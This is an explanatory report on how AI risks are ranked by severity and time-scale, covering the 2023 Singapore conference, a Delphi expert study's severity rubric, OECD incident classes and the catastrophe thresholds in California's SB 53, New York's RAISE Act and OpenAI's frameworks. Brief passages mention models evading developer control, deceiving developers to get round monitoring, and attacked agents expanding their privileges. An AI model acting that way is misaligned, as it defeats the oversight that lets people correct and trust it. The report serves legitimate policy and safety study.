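# Ranking Catastrophic AI Risks by Severity and Time-Scale

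## What it means to rank AI risks by severity and time

A ranking of AI risks sorts the dangers of AI by how much harm each could do and how soon. Governments, research institutes and AI companies use such rankings to decide what to study, regulate and fund first. Many rankings mix harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and invasions of privacy, with harms that have not yet happened, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help. The rankings also differ, partly because the people who make them expect different things of AI and partly because they measure different things.

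### Question 9 of the Singapore Conference

The first Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good (SCAI) is an early and fairly modest example. Singapore's government and the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit, hosted 42 delegates from 4 to 6 December 2023, and the delegates wrote a 74-page report from scratch in those three days. The guest list, SCAI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts*, includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as philosophers, investors and a policymaker from the United Arab Emirates. Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024) reports that the delegates cut 170 candidate questions about AI to 12 through indicative votes. It adds that people often arrive at such gatherings with their minds made up, some worried about short-term social risks and others about a threat to humanity's existence.

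The ninth of the 12 questions in the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023) is how to mitigate the catastrophic risks and ongoing harms of AI, given that opinions differ on their "severity, probability, time sensitivity, and recoverability". Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is. Time sensitivity is vaguer, and seems to cover both how soon a harm could come and how much worse a delay in acting would make it. Recoverability is whether a society could get back to where it was, and what it would have to give up to do so. Two people who agree on three of these can still rank a risk differently. For example, one might accept that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be severe, likely and soon, but rank it low because power can be restored.

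The delegates then listed some potential risks in a table, with their estimates of the time-scale of each. SCAI's website shows the table only as an image, so this summary relies on a secondhand account that may be incomplete, The Straits Times' *Global players list 12 most urgent concerns that AI poses to mankind* (2023), published on the last day of the conference. According to the article, the delegates judged that widespread social harm and AI-assisted cybercrime were already happening, and that an AI-driven economic collapse was plausible in the near future. The most catastrophic scenarios they listed included accelerated global warming and genocide with AI-enabled nuclear weapons.

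These placements give different kinds of information. The delegates placed cybercrime and social harm in the present but didn't say how severe they are. They did give a severity for warming and nuclear genocide, with no date for either. For economic collapse, they gave a rough date and used the word "plausible" instead of a probability. Since "near future" has no end date, nobody can say three years later whether the delegates were right.

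The delegates did not offer the list as a finding, so it would be unfair to rely on it too heavily. The foreword to the questions, SCAI (2023), describes them as a best effort and "certainly not final", and warns that they do not necessarily represent any individual participant's view and that their order reflects no hierarchy of importance. The Straits Times nonetheless ran them as the "most urgent concerns", moved Question 9 up to third place and gave it the heading "Will AI kill us?" The exercise is weak evidence about when any of these harms will come, because it involved only 42 invited people over three days and there is no published method behind the estimates. The delegates' observations about the task of ranking are more useful.

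### Hazard, harm and the rest of the vocabulary

Suppose a surveyor inspects an old house and finds a gutter that already drips on the doorstep, wiring that could start a fire, and foundations that are slowly sinking. A *hazard* is something that can do damage, such as the wiring. The *harm* is the damage itself, such as burnt rooms or an injured tenant. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, in a stated unit such as deaths or the cost of repair. *Likelihood* is the probability that a harm of a given severity happens within a stated period. The surveyor would give a likelihood by saying there is a one in fifty chance that a fire destroys the house within five years, not by calling the wiring risky. The *time-scale* is when the surveyor expects the harm, which is now for the gutter and within a decade for the foundations. If the surveyor sorts the faults into "repair now",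 "repair this year" and "keep an eye on it", each group is a *tier*.

The order of the faults depends on which property the surveyor sorts by. The gutter comes first by time-scale and last by severity.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats AI risks as causal paths from a hazard to a harm, and criticizes public discussion for often leaving the path out. Without the path, a single label can cover outcomes that differ widely in severity and likelihood. The label "cyberattacks", for example, covers both fraud with AI-written emails, which happens every day, and an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a month, which would be far more severe. Listing cyberattacks as "already happening" is accurate for the fraud but gives readers no information about the risk to hospitals.

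A survey can get round this by asking about each level of harm separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by a large international team in June 2026, did this with 272 experts and 24 risks. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. According to MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the main question was how likely each level of harm from a named risk is "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)" if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity. Someone who thought a risk would almost certainly do minor damage, with a small chance of disaster, could put 90 points near the bottom and two at the top.

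That one question covers severity, likelihood and time, but it treats time differently than the Singapore delegates did. They named a harm and estimated when it would come, whereas the Delphi team fixed the period and asked how likely the harm was within it. If an expert expects a disaster in 2033, the first method records that date. The second gives the disaster hardly any points, so the risk looks small only because the disaster is expected late.

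Tiers are simpler but discard more information. *What risks does AI pose?* (Jones, 2024) uses two: existing risks, such as discrimination and disinformation, and anticipated catastrophic ones, such as bioterrorism and war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, sorts weapons technologies into three tiers by date. It puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in the near term, autonomous drones and automated strategic command and control in an intermediate tier, and exotic technologies such as orbital weapons in the long term. These tiers are easy to read, but they don't show whether neighbouring tiers are two years apart or twenty.

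### Six risks that recur in the lists

*Cyberattacks* are break-ins, sabotage and theft by computer. AI can make them faster and cheaper by helping attackers find weak points and write malicious software. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, quotes the US State Department as confirming in October 2023 that North Korean and other state and criminal actors were trying this. *Biological weapons* are disease-causing agents or toxins used to kill or disable people. The worry is that AI could give the necessary expertise to people who now lack it.

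*Lethal autonomous weapons* select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. In a chapter on military AI as a global catastrophic risk (a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale), Maas, Matteucci and Cooke focus on swarms of these weapons. They also discuss *nuclear command-and-control failure*, a breakdown in the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to monitor, command and release its nuclear weapons. They outline six ways in which AI used in, around or against those systems could increase the danger.

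*Economic collapse* would be a sudden, deep breakdown of employment, markets or finance caused by AI, for instance if it displaced workers faster than the economy could absorb them. *Environmental destruction* covers damage to the climate and ecosystems from the energy, water and materials AI uses and the industrial activity it speeds up.

These six differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm. A cyberattack is intentional, a nuclear launch on a false alarm would be an accident, and economic collapse might not be anyone's intention. SCAI's text covers harm caused by accident, by intention or through wilful indifference, as well as harm that arises at the level of a whole system where no party is responsible. The delegates' example of system-level harm is widespread and irreversible addiction to a technology that no one entity developed.

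### Catastrophe without general intelligence

The Singapore delegates wrote that catastrophic harm can come without artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can. They reasoned that AI abilities in narrow domains could already lead to society-wide catastrophic risks. They therefore thought it was a mistake that much of the public argument about catastrophe focuses on when AGI will arrive.

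The delegates did not spell out their argument, but it is easy to reconstruct. How much damage a system can do depends on both how clever it is and what people let it control. The Future of Life Institute's page gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms that could do nothing except trade wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market. This supports the delegates up to a point, because it shows that narrow software can do very large damage very fast. But the market recovered most of the loss within the hour, so hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. "Could already" also describes a possibility without giving its probability.

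If the delegates are right, a ranking cannot date all its worst risks to the year its makers expect AGI. Each risk needs its own date, based on the ability it requires and the systems it would act through. For some risks, the date still depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. One expert in the Delphi study objected that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another held that severe misalignment between an AI's values and people's "remains probable" even with safeguards, because models are so complex and develop so quickly. Because these experts disagree about capability, they would put loss of control over AI in different tiers.

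### Warning signs

The delegates assumed that catastrophes may announce themselves, and that someone should be looking. For each risk they wanted to know what its warning signs are, who should watch for them and when the harm might come. They also asked who decides whether the risk is worth taking, and how people could limit the damage and recover if prevention failed. They wanted thresholds set in advance, for a mixed collection of indicators:

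- the computing power that goes into AI systems
- demonstrations of dangerous abilities
- job losses and lawsuits
- testimony from experts in different disciplines
- the spread of fake content, impersonations and cyberattacks

Increases in computing power and dangerous abilities can be detected before anyone is harmed. Job losses, lawsuits and impersonations can be counted only once harm has begun. These counts may be good enough for a slow harm such as mass unemployment, because the first hundred thousand lost jobs are a warning about the next million. They are of little use against a sudden harm such as an accidental nuclear launch. The delegates seem to have recognized this difficulty, since they asked for each risk's warning signs only "if possible" and added measures that do not depend on them: stress tests of critical systems before full deployment, independent audits, and international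 oversight for the most powerful AI.

They gave no number for any threshold, so the list does not specify when to raise an alarm. They wanted the thresholds set early because of the "boiling frog" problem, named after the old story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it is too late to jump. If people have not agreed beforehand on how much danger is too much, they can always find a reason to wait a little longer.

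### Why anyone ranks the risks

MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024), held at the Australian National University, asked how people should weigh acting on societal-scale risks from advanced AI against acting on harms they can predict more robustly. They have to choose because money and attention are limited. A safety researcher who spends the year on one cannot spend it on the other, and the same is true of a regulator's staff and a legislature's time.

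In 2023, people disagreed about whether to focus on immediate or existential risks from AI. That spring, more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the UK held a summit on AI safety that autumn, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter objecting that it overlooked immediate risks such as predictive policing (summarised in GovInsider's *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously as the climate crisis*). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected that too much attention to existential risk could stifle open-source AI and leave the knowledge with a few large companies. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) rejected the idea that the two kinds of risk must compete for attention and argued for discussing both. That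 is sensible for discussion, but anyone who divides a budget between the risks is ranking them, at least implicitly.

The other reason to rank risks is that some leave less time to prepare. The sinking foundations may do no harm for eight years, but if the repair takes seven, the owner has one year in which to start. The wiring could start a fire tomorrow, and an electrician can replace it in a week. To decide what to do first, the owner needs to know how long each repair takes, as well as how severe each risk is and how soon it could do harm. Few of the published lists include such a repair time. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Global Issues, July 2026) quotes Maria Ressa, co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, making the general point that "the cost of waiting is rising".

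Singapore's conference, SCAI, later turned to more practical priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) aimed to identify the areas of technical safety research that most deserve effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed, with contributors from organizations including the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the Shanghai AI Lab. People who disagree about which disaster is most likely may still agree on which research would help against several of them.

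The Singapore delegates of 2023 expected trouble agreeing on what counts as a "catastrophe", how likely each catastrophe is, and how far off it is. The definition has to come first, because nobody can estimate the probability or date of an event they have not defined. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) refers to "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people" and reserves "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The Singapore delegates did not settle on a definition. They concluded that the uncertainty calls for a range of approaches at once, and for more people and money than a single type of catastrophe would need.

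## Scales for measuring how bad a harm is

The core research team for the 2025 Delphi study, from MIT and the University of Queensland, gave the experts a *severity rubric*, a table that defines each of the five levels of harm for every kind of harm. The experts used these definitions to divide their points among the levels. The study's estimates of catastrophe therefore depend on where the team set the threshold for the highest level.

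### The five-level rubric

The levels are negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic, numbered 1 to 5. Five of the ten kinds of harm are material: deaths and injuries, and damage to infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, discrimination (which the rubric calls "differential treatment"), and harm to human and civil rights, to democratic norms and to privacy. The full grid in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* therefore has fifty cells. This table shortens four of the ten columns:

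| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained leak of basic data at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1M | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1M–$100M | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
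| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100M–$10B | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100B–$10T and above | Total surveillance state, or worldwide loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

"Casualties" can include the injured. But the minor level excludes any loss of life, so the first death presumably raises an event to substantial. For infrastructure, a city-wide power cut is minor, hospitals that cannot function are substantial, a nationwide internet blackout is severe, and power cuts across several countries are catastrophic.

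Two people who know the death toll and the financial cost should choose the same level in the first two columns. The columns without numbers require more judgment. Under differential treatment, for example, the minor level extends to "systemic" discrimination and the substantial level to "institutionalized" discrimination, and it is hard to tell from the words alone which is worse.

Most disasters do several kinds of harm at once. For such cases, MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied. A blackout that killed 40 people and cost $3 billion would be substantial by deaths but severe by financial cost, so it would count as severe.

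### From CSET to Mylius to the survey

The ten columns originated with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) is a framework for sorting reports of harm from AI. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. CSET left severity for a future version, so the five levels come from another source.

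An earlier severity field in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, had five levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. "Severe" covered incidents that killed or gravely injured a small number of people, or nearly did. In the Delphi rubric, "severe" starts at about a hundred deaths, so anyone who compares "severe" incidents across sources should check which scale each source uses.

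The Delphi team adapted CSET's framework and a scale written by Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Mylius wanted a language model to be able to rate a large and growing number of incident reports, so the scale needed criteria the model could apply and, where possible, numbers (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). The model first summarises an incident and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. In spot checks, about a fifth of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points, more often in the columns without numbers. MIT, which hosts the resulting tracker, now reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

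Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing in different columns. A 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but it need not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm. The Delphi study, however, had experts take the highest level from any column and report a single set of probabilities, which requires a 4 to mean roughly the same thing in every column. Many of the rubric's problems come from this change in how the levels are used. The team recognized the difficulty and suggested that a separate Delphi study could settle the anchors.

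### One incident, column by column

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tried the MIT severity scale on ten documented incidents. One was an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API tokens, which work like passwords for software.

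The description of the incident includes no injuries, power cuts or stolen money, so physical harm, infrastructure damage and financial loss are all negligible. If each email address belongs to one person, the breach affected about 35,000 people. That is above the limit of 1,000 for a minor breach and well below the limit of 1 million for a substantial one, so the privacy harm is substantial. No other type of harm is rated higher, so the incident as a whole is also substantial, or level 3. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2–3.

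Even this easy case requires some choices about what to rate. The rubric counts people, and a rater who counted the 1.5 million tokens instead would call the breach severe. Rating only the realized harm also leaves out the danger of what could have happened. Gomez and colleagues thought the exposure could have reached level 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited it, and treated it as a near miss.

The highest-level rule also discards every score below the maximum. In another of the ten cases, thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others, including minors, without their consent, at a peak of roughly 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues scored this at level 3 in several categories and at level 4 in none. The rule therefore ranks it equal to a leaked list of email addresses, because the scale has no way to add up harms across categories. Elsewhere in the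 paper, they put the images at level 4–5 in aggregate, reasoning that each one might score 2–3 and there were millions. Their judgement seems reasonable, but it does not follow from the scale's descriptions.

Part of the trouble is that no column covers the main harms in the Grok case, distress and loss of dignity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has since grown from ten categories to 13, adding psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true). The new categories should help with cases like Grok, but they still don't provide a way to add harms together.

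### Gaps, wide levels and doubtful equivalences

The scale has a gap between severe harms, which stop at $10 billion in financial loss or property damage, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but the team raised it after a pilot test in which six experts filled in the survey while thinking aloud. The testers objected that $10 billion was too low compared with the other levels.

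The team agreed and raised the floor of the "catastrophic" level from $10 billion to $100 billion. Estimated damage from cybercrime was already above $10 billion a year, so the old threshold would have counted a loss that the world absorbs every year as a catastrophe. Earlier work on global catastrophic risks also tended to start at $100 billion or more. The team left the ceiling of the "severe" level at $10 billion, which created a gap between the two levels. It decided against adding a sixth level to fill the gap because the extra work for the experts would outweigh the gain in precision. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would also have closed the gap, but it would have made that level wider.

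One expert on the panel thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI decisions under $20 billion a year. A loss of $20 billion in a single year falls between the rubric's severity levels, but the same annual loss over the survey's five years adds up to $100 billion, which is catastrophic. The rubric gives no period for its dollar amounts, so two experts with identical expectations could have assigned their points differently, depending on whether they were thinking of one year or five.

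The severe level is also very wide. For deaths it runs from about 100 to 1 million, or four orders of magnitude, so an airliner crash that killed 200 people and an epidemic that killed 900,000 would both be severe. For money it covers only three orders of magnitude, so the ratio of dollars to deaths changes between levels. Substantial starts at one death or $1 million, and severe at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate $1 million with one death. Catastrophic starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. With the original floor of $10 billion, it would have been $10,000 per death. By this measure the pilot testers had a point, and raising the floor to $100 billion only partly fixed the mismatch.

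Harms that aren't measured in numbers are harder to compare. Authoritarian lock-in, meaning a regime that people could no longer remove, is rated as severe as just over 1 million deaths. The team doubts this and suggests that lock-in may be closer to 100 million deaths. Election interference with widespread misinformation is rated minor, the same level as a loss of $10,000, and many people would object to that too. Better data would not settle these comparisons, because they depend on how much weight a person gives to political freedom, money and life. Gomez and colleagues add that scales with thresholds handle casualties and property damage more easily than diffuse or cumulative harms, so the choice of scale affects which victims get attention.

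The scale has no column for harm to animals or to AI systems. The environmental column covers ecosystems and the extinction of species, but a great many animals could suffer without affecting the rating in that column. AI welfare was one of the survey's 24 risks, and the team told experts to rate it using the column for human and civil rights, adjusted for AI systems. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low ratings that the risk is unimportant.

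Recoverability, which the Singapore delegates had listed next to severity, hardly appears either. The environmental column explicitly ranks reversible damage lower, but elsewhere a harm that people can undo in a week may get the same level as a permanent one. Gomez and colleagues test for irreversibility separately in their own framework, by asking whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and, finally, restore society to its earlier state.

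### The OECD's classes of events

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, starts from what has happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments to propose these classes:

- An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to harm through the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Near misses belong here.
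- An *AI incident* is an event in which such harm occurs, directly or indirectly. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.
- A *serious AI incident* involves a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious harm of one of the other kinds.
- An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources.

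A hazard becomes an incident as soon as any harm occurs, however small, whereas the later classes depend on how large the harm is. Some hazards are therefore far more worrying than most incidents. For example, a fault that almost shut down a national power grid would be a hazard, while a chatbot error that cost a customer $50 would be an incident. Perset and Aranda address this by adding a category called *serious AI hazard*, for events that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

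None of these classes is defined by a number. Each jurisdiction may decide what counts as serious, and whether an event is a disaster depends on the resources of the people it hits. Damage of $50 million might overwhelm a small island state but not a large, rich country. It would count as substantial in both places on the Delphi rubric. The OECD's approach better reflects how people experience a disaster, while the rubric makes it easier to compare events.

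Perset and Aranda also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one. MIT's tracker, by contrast, rates each incident separately, and MIT warns that it therefore misses diffuse harms such as worker displacement.

An investigator can pick one of the OECD's classes once an event or near miss has taken place. The Delphi experts had to judge risks whose outcome nobody knew, so one class would not have been enough. For example, "serious incident" would poorly describe the risk of cyberattacks over five years, because the outcome could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

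Records of past events are also a poor guide to harms that have not happened yet. For example, MIT had counted only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible, while the Delphi panel put environmental harm among the five risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic mitigation. These findings are compatible, because a database of single incidents would not show damage that builds up across thousands of data centres, but the incident record does not support the panel's estimate either.

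### Scales published in 2026

There is still no standard scale. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the field still lacks standardised classification systems for AI incidents, and that existing definitions disagree about whether near misses count. It also asks whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many. On a scale with thresholds, counting it one way or the other can change its severity level, as it does for the Grok images.

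Some of the new scales cover a narrower range of events. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an AI agent does when someone attacks it, on seven levels from L0 to L6. L0 means no harmful effect, and L1 means that a safeguard blocked the attempt. The next levels cover completed actions:

- L2: the action affects only the current user, who can reverse it
- L3: the action affects only the current user and is irreversible
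- L4: the effect reaches another person, an outside address or shared data
- L5: the action expands access or privileges

L6 is for a chain of completed harmful actions that escalate. The score is the highest level reached, much as in the Delphi rubric, although L6 gives some weight to accumulated actions. The scale measures the kind of action, not the size of the damage. An agent that permanently deleted years of one user's work would score L3, and one that sent a trivial message to an outside address would score L4. That may be sensible for software tests, where there is often no real damage to measure, but the scale can't be used to compare an agent's mistake with a death or a financial loss.

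*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights incidents involving autonomous vehicles by severity, using a modified version of KABCO, the scale American police use for injuries in road crashes. About 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were substantial, so the weights did little to distinguish between them.

Labels such as "minor" and "severe" rank harms but don't show how far apart they are. On the Delphi rubric, a move from substantial to severe could mean one extra death or hundreds of thousands. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) therefore measures how unevenly harm ratings are distributed, using a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It applies the index to 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker, each rated for ten kinds of harm, and finds the strongest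 concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms.

They suggest looking more closely at these categories when setting priorities. These are not necessarily the categories with the most severe harms. The tracker contains hardly any direct environmental damage rated above negligible, so the high concentration in that category probably means that nearly all its incidents share the lowest rating.

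## Where catastrophic harm begins

The Delphi team called a harm catastrophic if it killed more than a million people. California law applies the word to a risk to just over fifty people, while in a well-known forecasting tournament it meant the death of a tenth of humanity. Each definition suits its purpose, but a "5% chance of catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows which one is being used.

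### The published thresholds

California enacted the lowest of these thresholds in September 2025, in a law known as SB 53. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

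- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The statute requires one of the three kinds of conduct as well as the casualties or damage, but some summaries misstate this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the conduct as an alternative to the casualties and damage, which would make a model's escape from control a catastrophic risk even if it couldn't hurt anyone.

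New York's RAISE Act first used a different term, "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage (TechRepublic, *RAISE Act*). An amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this with California's definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text also states that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a one-day drop in a large company's stock cannot meet the $1 billion threshold by itself (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

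OpenAI sets a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models, uses the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

The remaining definitions cover disasters of every kind, including those caused by AI. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not be a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be. They did not set an exact threshold between the two.

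The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers events serious enough to harm human civilization significantly, or set it back, on a global scale, but it sets no numerical threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, provided the federal assessment of these risks that Congress wanted. It covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

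The highest threshold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Scope | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion | One incident involving a frontier model | Safety plans and incident reports |
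| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion, leaving out share values | One incident involving a frontier model | Safety plans and incident reports |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands, counting grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | New risks from frontier AI | Choosing which abilities to track and guard |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million is enough, 10,000 is not | $10 trillion is enough, $10 billion is not | Global, any cause | Academic study |
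| US Act of 2022 | No figure | No figure | Global, any cause | Federal assessment and planning |
| Forecasting tournament | About 800 million | No figure | Global, within five years | Forecasts that organisers can score |

The highest death threshold is 16 million times the lowest (800 million divided by 50). This ratio understates the difference, because 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet California's threshold. The money thresholds are closer together, ranging from $1 billion to $10 trillion, a factor of 10,000.

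The definitions also weigh deaths against money differently. California's SB 53 equates 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million per casualty. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper reference point works out to $1 million per death, and the Delphi rubric's top level to $100,000. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its rate is $100 million. Relative to a deadly disaster, a purely financial one therefore has to be far larger to meet OpenAI's definition than to meet the Delphi rubric's. A $100 billion loss would be catastrophic on the Delphi rubric and about a hundred times the SB 53 threshold, but it would fall short of OpenAI's severe harm.

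### Why the thresholds are so far apart

The right threshold for catastrophic harm depends on what happens when someone crosses it. In California, the definition mostly determines what the largest developers must plan for and disclose. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. These duties are a small burden compared with the harm they might help prevent. If the legislature had set the threshold at 10 million deaths, companies could have omitted from their plans almost every disaster that emergency services have ever dealt with.

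The effective threshold for incident reports is lower still. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", and one injury can be enough if it results from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and determine how the model responds). Some incidents count even if nobody is hurt, such as when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. In New York, a developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

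A threshold of fifty deaths is too low for studying the collapse of civilization. Many airliner crashes, ferry accidents and building fires kill more people than that, and a study that included them all would be about disasters in general. The tournament's organisers also needed an outcome that nobody could dispute afterwards. The death of a tenth of humanity is a crude threshold, but people could tell whether an event had met it.

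OpenAI best shows how a framework's purpose affects its threshold for catastrophic harm, because it uses two thresholds at once. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. (It leaves out the serious injuries that California counts, although it presents its figures only as examples.) OpenAI acknowledges that this framework and its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. It set a higher threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. That framework also has heavier consequences, since it can require OpenAI to stop developing a model.

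However, the purpose of reporting doesn't explain why a threshold should be 50 people rather than 100. California's bill began with a threshold of more than 100 people, according to both a California State Assembly analysis and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and New York's began at 100.

### Accumulation, cause, irreversibility and imminence

Whether harm counts as catastrophic depends on more than its size. California's earlier draft covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law covers only a single incident. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to commit 200 thefts of $10 million each. A regulator could have treated them as one $2 billion scheme under the draft, but would have to argue that they are one incident under the enacted law. If that argument failed, each theft would fall far below the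 $1 billion threshold.

Slow harms, such as discrimination by automated systems across a whole economy, are almost entirely excluded. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, think this is a mistake. They define intolerable risks broadly enough to include severe harm to human rights, worsening inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms, and they want thresholds to cover small harms that compound as well as sudden disasters. Their definition covers more of the harm AI might do, but it is much harder to apply because it gives no figure for how much inequality is intolerable.

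The second test is how much the AI contributed. SB 53 requires a material contribution. The original New York bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a standard the Future of Privacy Forum considers narrower. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.

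California also exempts information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). Without this condition, a developer could point to a rival's chatbot as the other source. Each new model could then be slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total danger could grow without any single release looking important. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can take back. OpenAI avoids the same problem by using a fixed baseline of 2021.

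A third test is whether people can undo the harm. OpenAI requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A sudden disaster can therefore qualify even if a country later rebuilds everything, but a slow harm must be beyond repair. SB 53 has no such test, so $1 billion of damage counts the same whether builders repair it within a year or nobody can ever repair it.

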